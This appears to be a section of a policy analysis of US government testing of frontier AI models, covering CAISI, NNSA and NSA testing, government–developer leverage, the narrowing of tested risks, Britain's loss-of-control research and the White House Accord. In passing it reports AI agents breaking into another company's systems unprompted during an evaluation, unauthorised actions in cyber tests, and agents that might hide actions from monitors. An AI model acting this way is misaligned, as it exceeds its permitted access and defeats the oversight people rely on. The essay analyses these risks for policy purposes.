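CAISI's testing of Anthropic's models survived even though some offices of its parent, the Commerce Department, removed Anthropic's products from their systems in early March. Testing a model is separate from buying it, and by 5 May CAISI's agreement with Anthropic was continuing on updated terms. Anthropic mentions CAISI's researchers in its account of the June classifier, which suggests that the two were still in contact then. American organisations also tested Mythos 5.1 in September, but Kelly's account of the Financial Times report on this doesn't establish that CAISI was one of them.

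#### Testing with the NSA

The NSA's position is odd because the agency belongs to the Defense Department, which is still excluding Claude. The D.C. Circuit's ruling concerns products in the department's systems, so the NSA can probably still test an Anthropic model to decide whether the model's hacking abilities pass the threshold. Neither the NSA nor Anthropic has publicly confirmed such a test. Given the NSA's role under the June order and the government's interest in Mythos, it would be strange if none had taken place.

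Testing of AI models for nuclear risks stopped, even though the government's knowledge is most exclusive in that field. Testing with CAISI continued while officials badly wanted to know how good Anthropic's models were at hacking. This suggests that the exchange depends more on the government's need for information than on the developer's need for secrets.

### Why nuclear and cyber testing give different answers

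The five conditions hold much better for nuclear testing than for cyber testing:

| Condition | Nuclear testing | Cyber testing |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge stays exclusive | Yes, since the law keeps others from supplying it | Partly, since developers can test most hacking abilities themselves |
| Each new model needs it again | Yes, if the developer wants to know what the model can do | Yes, since each model may fall on either side of a secret threshold |
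| Developer can't keep the benefit | Partly, since results go out of date but the classifier remains | Mostly no, since repairs to a product last |
| Withdrawal is credible | Yes, since NNSA issued stop-work orders in 2026 | Mostly no, since the NSA would lose sight of the strongest models |
| Government doesn't need the developer more | Probably | Doubtful |

NNSA's withdrawal had no visible effect on Anthropic's releases, although this evidence suggests the agency should have considerable leverage over the company. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, less than six weeks after the president's order, and has released several more models since. It has never said that it delayed a model for lack of a nuclear test.

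This is probably because the help was worth little to Anthropic commercially, however hard it would be to replace. No law requires a nuclear evaluation before release, and few customers are likely to ask for one. Anthropic doesn't publish NNSA's results, so it can't use them to reassure anybody. NNSA's knowledge may matter greatly to public safety, but threatening to withdraw it only influences a company that would suffer from losing it. NNSA may also have quietly resumed testing before these releases, which would make the releases weaker evidence.

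The classifier also leaves Anthropic less dependent on NNSA, which has already shared its list of warning signs and can't take that knowledge back. The classifier may slowly get worse as people find new ways to phrase dangerous requests, and Anthropic would then need NNSA's help again or have to make do with outside experts.

NNSA's withdrawal was also a strange kind of threat, because the president ordered it over a dispute about military contracts and NNSA didn't ask Anthropic to change a model. Developers now know that the government can cut off nuclear testing for reasons unrelated to safety, and they have no reason to think that changing a release would prevent that.

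The NSA has less leverage in cyber testing. If it refused to test a model, the developer would lose a useful second opinion but would also avoid up to 30 days of government access and the risk of an unwelcome label. A developer might prefer that. Refusing would also leave the NSA knowing less about a tool that hostile states could soon be using.

The government still influences the release of models that are good at hacking, but mainly by approving trusted partners and restricting exports. The NSA's expertise may help the government decide when to use these powers, so it could indirectly add to its leverage.

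This could change if the tests mattered more to the companies. For example, if federal agencies bought only models that NNSA had evaluated, a developer that went without the evaluation would lose sales. In the inequality above, *v* would rise sharply even though NNSA's knowledge had not changed, so the leverage would come mostly from the purchasing rule.

### Has the dependence reversed?

In 2024 Anthropic went to the government for expertise it couldn't get elsewhere. By April 2026 the government seemed to be seeking Anthropic's help. Axios reported on 19 April that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, even though the NSA's parent department was telling a court that Anthropic's technology endangered national security. If the country's main cyber agency needs a company's model even during such a dispute, it is hard to see how the agency could threaten to withdraw from a test.

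Anthropic had given Mythos to only about 40 organisations and had named 12 of them. One of the sources said the NSA was among the unnamed agencies with access. One source said that use was also spreading elsewhere in the Pentagon, which made the episode more awkward for the department. Two days before the report, Amodei had met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to discuss the government's use of the model.

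The evidence that the NSA is using Mythos is decent but not conclusive. Axios relied on two unnamed sources, and Reuters couldn't immediately verify the story (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). Judge Lin cited news reports that the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy the model, but didn't establish this independently. She noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would seek such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

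Axios didn't know what the NSA was doing with Mythos. Other organisations mostly used it to look for weaknesses in their own systems. If the NSA was doing the same, it needed Mythos for defence and would be vulnerable if an adversary got a similar model first. If it was only trying the model out, or assessing how dangerous it was, Axios's report is much weaker evidence that the NSA depends on Mythos.

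Hegseth's behaviour in February is consistent with the Axios report. He told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and threatened to use a law meant for essential supplies. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreement on a contract. The department evidently wanted both to use Claude and to set the terms.

Conservatives who supported the department saw dependence on a supplier as a reason to be firm. Joel Thayer, quoted in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Anthropic denied wanting a veto over particular operations, and it had no technical means of enforcing its two restrictions. But Thayer's worry is reasonable for any government that relies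 on a few companies, because a company's refusal does more harm as its model becomes more useful.

The government has limited protection against this because it can keep a model it has already installed. Anthropic can't alter or shut down Claude on the department's systems, and the model doesn't get worse by itself. To upgrade, though, the department needs a new model from the company. The government therefore depends on the developer much as a developer depends on testing. What each has already received stays useful for a while but becomes less valuable as new models appear, so each needs the other again.

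The government depends heavily on frontier developers as a group, but less on any one of them, including Anthropic. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers. Hours after the break, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would put its models on the Pentagon's classified network, and by May eight companies had agreements for such work. Replacing Claude might take months, and Mythos Preview may have been better at hacking than any other model in April, but such leads rarely last long.

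Agencies also still control several things that developers can't produce themselves. One is clearance for classified work, which took Anthropic 18 months to get. A company that lost its clearance therefore couldn't quickly return to the most secret projects, and a newcomer would have to wait before competing for them. Another is secret knowledge of real attackers, which a company can't get by building a better model.

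Contracts are the strongest of these levers. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had asked it about the designation. For most companies, losses on that scale would outweigh any benefit from a government test.

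Anthropic still refused to drop its two restrictions, so even this much pressure has limits when a company thinks its basic principles are at stake. Anthropic may be more willing to give way on smaller things, such as delaying a model by a month. It still wants the government's business, and on 27 October it announced a new agreement that gives government buyers a 40% discount on Claude.

Clearances and contracts therefore give the government as a whole plenty of power over developers, but CAISI and NNSA can't use most of it. CAISI doesn't grant military clearances or decide which companies win defence contracts, and an evaluator who threatened a company with the loss of either would destroy the trust that makes voluntary testing work. After Lin's ruling, officials also face a legal risk if they use contracts to punish a company for what it says in public. A developer that disagrees with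 CAISI about a release date knows this, and can probably decline its advice without losing much.

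## Does the exchange confine testing to security risks?

The US government's own tests are now mostly confined to security risks. Since 2024, the government has removed discrimination, privacy and the danger of a model acting on its own from its official lists of what to test for, and its newest programme covers only hacking. The agencies' expertise made it easier to narrow the tests, but the change of president explains the timing better. Britain's institute also works closely with security agencies but still studies how people might lose control of AI systems.

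### How the list of risks shrank

In NSM-25, a White House memorandum of October 2024, President Biden told the AI Safety Institute to test for "cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy, and other risks as appropriate". He assigned nuclear risks to the Energy Department. He also wanted the institute's tests to address risks to human rights, civil rights and civil liberties "as appropriate", and gave privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression as examples. The institute was also to write guidance on societal risks, such as people using models to harass or impersonate others.

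Biden didn't give these risks equal weight. He set the institute a deadline only for testing four capabilities that might threaten national security: helping with cyberattacks, speeding up the development of biological or chemical weapons, carrying out malicious behaviour without human help, and automating the building of other dangerous models. None of the four concerned rights, so officials could have put off tests for risks to rights indefinitely.

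Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped autonomy and rights from the institute's list of risks when he turned it into CAISI. *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, dated 3 June 2025, said CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick also gave the office new work on foreign AI, including a search for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. CAISI therefore had explicit instructions to look for hidden misbehaviour in a Chinese model, but not in an American one.

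President Trump's June 2026 order limited its classified benchmark to "advanced cyber capabilities". Three days later he rescinded NSM-25, which contained the only presidential instruction to test companies' models for autonomy and rights.

| Date | Document | Risks named for testing | Dropped since the previous document |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Biden's memorandum | Cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear risks, autonomy, and rights "as appropriate" | |
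| June 2025 | Lutnick's statement on CAISI | Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Autonomy and rights |
| June 2026 | Trump's order on cyber testing | Cyber risks | Biological and chemical risks |

The table makes the narrowing look a little neater than it was, because the three documents have different purposes. Biden was dividing up all the government's testing of frontier models, Lutnick was describing one office, and Trump was adding a programme without cancelling CAISI's other work. Nuclear risks are missing from Lutnick's list because they had never been CAISI's job. According to NIST, CAISI's agreements of May 2026 still cover national security risks in general, so the government probably still tests for biological and chemical risks. Lutnick's "such as" also lets CAISI examine other dangers if it can demonstrate them.

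Autonomy has partly returned as a concern, through the government's rules for the AI it uses. In the White House memorandum that replaced Biden's, Trump told national security agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". He defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. But the requirement doesn't cover models that the agencies don't use, and the public may never learn the results of the checks.

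On rights, Trump told the same agencies not to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, criticizes Trump for offering no equivalent to the framework Biden issued alongside his own memorandum, which banned some government uses of AI and required extra scrutiny of others. But both presidents' rules on this subject cover how the government uses AI, so they would not show whether a company's new model discriminates against its users.

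### How expertise could narrow the tests

If a testing body attracts companies by offering knowledge about weapons and attackers, the companies will mostly bring it questions about those subjects. The specialists who help are chemists, hackers and nuclear engineers, and their agencies pay for their time out of budgets meant for other missions. The NSA can easily justify spending a month testing a model's hacking ability, but would struggle to justify a month testing whether it treats job applicants fairly. After a few years the testing body has good tests for weapons and very little else, and it plans its next work around the tests it already has.

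Some evidence that the exchange confines testing to security risks comes from before Trump returned to office. Biden wanted broad testing, but the list of subjects was already narrow wherever secrets were involved. His plans for classified testing covered only weapons and hacking, and the TRAINS Taskforce's list also left out autonomy.

Biden's overall mandate for testing was still broad, because he assigned the non-security risks to a civilian institute that could test for them without classified information. Classified expertise didn't have to limit the institute's work as it had the security agencies'.

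The choice of subjects doesn't fit the theory that exclusive knowledge decides what the government tests very well either. Lutnick kept biology, which the theory suggests should have been the first subject to go because private groups already test for it well. Trump built his classified programme around hacking, where the developers themselves are among the best testers in the world. Fear of a particular capability is a better explanation. A month after Anthropic reported on Mythos Preview's hacking ability, Axios described officials who wanted to understand the security implications of powerful models before they reached the market. It called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

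### How far politics narrowed them

Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. When Lutnick refounded the institute in June, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", although the institute had no power to regulate anyone. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy of the plan that the administration released that July, similarly criticizes Biden's order for foreshadowing an "onerous regulatory regime". In the plan, the administration also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks.

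The NSA and NNSA knew roughly as much about weapons and hacking when Lutnick made his statement in June 2025 as they had when Biden issued his memorandum eight months earlier, but different people were writing the lists of risks to test. Whether testing covers risks to rights depends almost entirely on who writes those lists.

The administration remained interested in bias. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the new memorandum lists a July 2025 executive order that stops the federal government from using AI models with "ideological biases or social agendas". Officials would hardly have made bias a condition of purchase if they had thought it was too hard to measure or none of the government's business. They shifted their concern from discrimination to ideology, and addressed it through purchasing rather than testing.

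It is less clear why autonomy was dropped, since Lutnick gave no reason. The word "demonstrable" suggests that he considered it speculative, which was a defensible view in mid-2025. But the Action Plan proposed a research programme, with CAISI's participation, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on controlling AI systems, so the administration wasn't opposed to the whole subject.

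Observers disagreed about how much the refounding mattered. Carvao (2025), in an opinion article, saw a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, said the institute's core mission had continued under a new name. Both were partly right, since Lutnick dropped the emphasis on long-term risk and public accountability but kept the weapons and cyber tests much as before.

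The safety review in Trump's June 2026 order is voluntary and covers only hacking. Biden's, which Trump had abolished 17 months earlier, required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The marketing news site PPC Land overstated the similarity when it called the order a "full circle".

CAISI's list shrank for political reasons, but expertise probably affected which subjects stayed on it, because some had agencies to defend them. If Lutnick had cut chemical weapons, officials at Homeland Security and the Energy Department would have had reason to object, because the subject is part of their job. No large agency is responsible for the risks from AI systems that act on their own, so he could drop autonomy without that kind of opposition.

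### Britain kept studying loss of control

Britain changed its institute's name four months before the United States did. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, not on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, criticised the decision to drop bias. Kyle insisted that the AI Security Institute's work wouldn't change.

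Three days earlier, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration at an AI summit in Paris, so it was easy to suspect that ministers were trying to please the new American administration.

Kyle's assurance has held up fairly well, except on bias. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute listed autonomous behaviour and human influence among its main areas of testing, alongside cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Human influence has little to do with weapons, and studying it does not require an intelligence agency. The British government also funds research on "unintended autonomous behaviour or potential loss of control" through the Alignment Project.

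The work continued in 2026, when the institute's researchers counted unauthorised actions in their cyber tests of Mythos 5. Testers can therefore learn a good deal about control from cyber tests if they watch for actions that nobody asked for, so an official list of subjects only roughly indicates what a test can reveal.

British and American testers both work with security agencies, and both governments dropped bias from their lists of risks to test, although one was Labour and the other Republican. Perhaps governments tend to neglect rights once they treat AI as a security problem, or perhaps both were responding to the same American politics. But only the United States also dropped autonomy, so close ties to security agencies can't be enough to make a government drop it.

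Funding may explain part of the difference. The British institute has much more money than CAISI and can afford its own specialists in autonomy, while CAISI relies more on staff on loan from other agencies. If funding does matter, testing is most likely to be confined to security risks when the testing body is both poorly funded and dependent on security agencies, as CAISI largely is. However, a comparison of two countries is weak evidence.

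### The case for a narrow remit

The best argument for a narrow remit is that the government should do what nobody else can. Only people with clearances can tell whether a model has worked out a nuclear secret, but academics and journalists can check a released model for racial bias by sending it matched questions and comparing the answers. Courts and civil rights agencies also already deal with discrimination. An office as small as CAISI could easily take on more work than it can do well.

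Weapons testing also has support in both parties. MacKenzie attributed the institute's survival to backing from lawmakers of both parties, industry and the public. The TRAINS Taskforce continued after the president who inspired it left office, and then grew. Few Americans want a chatbot to help make nerve gas, but they disagree bitterly about what counts as bias or censorship. A tester that has to rule on those questions may lose the trust of half the country, which would hurt its weapons testing too.

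Republicans on the U.S. House science committee have published a draft bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), that would give CAISI's work a legal basis. It would set up a centre to measure risks to national and economic security, funded at $20 million a year, about a third more than CAISI's reported funding for 2026. Companies could volunteer for classified and unclassified tests of cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The centre would have no power to regulate, and no government could regulate a company's related activities using information the company had given the centre.

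The draft allows broader work than its title suggests. The centre would support voluntary standards on robustness and interpretability, its director could evaluate any AI system that seemed relevant, and the draft does not define "economic security". A future director could probably study autonomous behaviour under this law. The narrow label has an advantage here, since it might protect such broader work from political attack.

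However, the argument from survival is weaker than it looks. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the British institute in 2023, and it survived Labour's victory in 2024 with a much wider range of research. An office that survives by giving up whatever the current president dislikes may also have to give up something more important next time. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, anticipated part of this problem in its *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024). It welcomed Biden's memorandum but urged the government to turn its recommendations into policy whatever the result of the coming election, and to move from voluntary commitments to compulsory requirements. Congress did neither before Trump rescinded the memorandum.

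### The case against it

Weapons and cyber tests mostly measure capability, meaning what a model can do for a malicious user. Propensity tests measure whether a model will do something harmful that nobody requested. The tester gives the model an ordinary job, leaves it an opportunity to break the rules, and observes what it does. In such a test, one model might stop at an access restriction and report the problem, while another with the same hacking score might bypass it.

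In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation without being instructed to. Tests for misuse don't capture the risk of agents doing this on their own. The NSA's benchmark might have shown that those agents were capable of the break-in, but it would not have shown that they were inclined to attempt it.

Since that summer, a model acting against instructions has been a demonstrable risk in any ordinary sense. CAISI could therefore start testing for it without new orders from the Commerce Secretary. It may have done so already, but outsiders can't tell because officials have stopped it from publishing its reports.

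A narrow test can also mislead people who don't know how narrow it is. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that if a private audit leaves out major risks, customers may mistake its limited finding for an endorsement of the whole system. A government test carries even more authority. If a hospital hears that federal experts examined a model before its release, it might reasonably assume they checked whether the model misleads its users.

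Outsiders also can't fully make up for the missing tests. A university team can check a public model for discrimination, but only after millions of people have begun to use it, and usually without access to a version with its safeguards removed. CAISI gets access before release and meets regularly with the engineers who could fix any problems. Early access and regular meetings would be just as useful for finding unfair or manipulative behaviour as for finding dangerous chemistry capabilities, and neither requires classified information.

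A narrow remit makes sense for the NSA and the TRAINS Taskforce, whose members should stick to what they know, but much less for CAISI, because no other civilian office in the US government sees so many unreleased models. Biden's arrangement, which gave classified subjects to specialists and the rest to a generalist institute, was better designed than what replaced it. However, he left office before it was clear whether the institute would really have tested models for risks to rights.

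### Does the White House Accord fill the gap?

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which fills part of the gap on paper. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that "super intelligence" here just means AI. The Accord therefore applies to the models these companies are training and selling now.

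Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should also keep models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
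2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

The first layer restores much of what Lutnick had dropped. Alignment and unintended hacking, which concern what a model does on its own, appear alongside the familiar weapons risks in a document the president signed. Mascellino connects the wording to recent incidents disclosed by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Events seem to have widened the agenda in September, much as they had narrowed it to hacking in June.

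Security officials are running the follow-up. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed on the deadlines with the companies. Emil Michael, who had written the Defense Department's case against Anthropic, is a vice chair. If these officials can press companies about alignment, people with security backgrounds aren't necessarily interested only in weapons.

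But the Accord gives the work to the companies instead of government testers. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the Accord as a formal version of industry self-regulation. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty and mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks was satisfied that companies were accepting responsibility.

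The Accord had no deadlines until the White House published some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company should have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a public timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards and should aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. No deadline requires an auditor to finish an audit, so a company could meet them all before anyone outside it had examined any of its controls.

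Desai mainly objects that the Accord doesn't define who can be an auditor or what independence means. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the awkward parts. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells this kind of assessment, and has an obvious interest in stricter rules about who can do it, but the objection is still a good one. Financial auditors work under detailed conflict-of-interest rules because a client who chooses and pays the auditor has some influence over the result.

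Auditing a control is also different from testing a model. An auditor can confirm that a company monitors its agents every day and that somebody reads the alerts, but this doesn't show whether the monitoring would catch an agent that was hiding its actions. Testing that would take people who can run the propensity tests described above, and an ordinary accounting or security firm may not have any. Non-profit evaluators such as METR do this kind of work, but the Accord doesn't require a company to choose one.

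The Accord and CAISI's agreements also cover different companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have accepted both. Microsoft has a testing agreement but isn't among the Accord's six signatories, while Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord but have announced no testing agreement with CAISI. Meta could therefore have an auditor for its internal controls but no agreement for the government to test its models for chemical weapons risks, while Microsoft could have the government testing but no auditor.

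The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, lists loss of control and harmful manipulation as risks that developers should assess, along with weapons and cyberattacks. American companies that follow the code in Europe will presumably use the same assessments at home.

Privacy and discrimination get even less attention. They are missing from CAISI's current list, the NSA's benchmark and the risks named in the Accord. A company whose model screened job applicants unfairly could meet every White House deadline without anyone having tested the model for discrimination.
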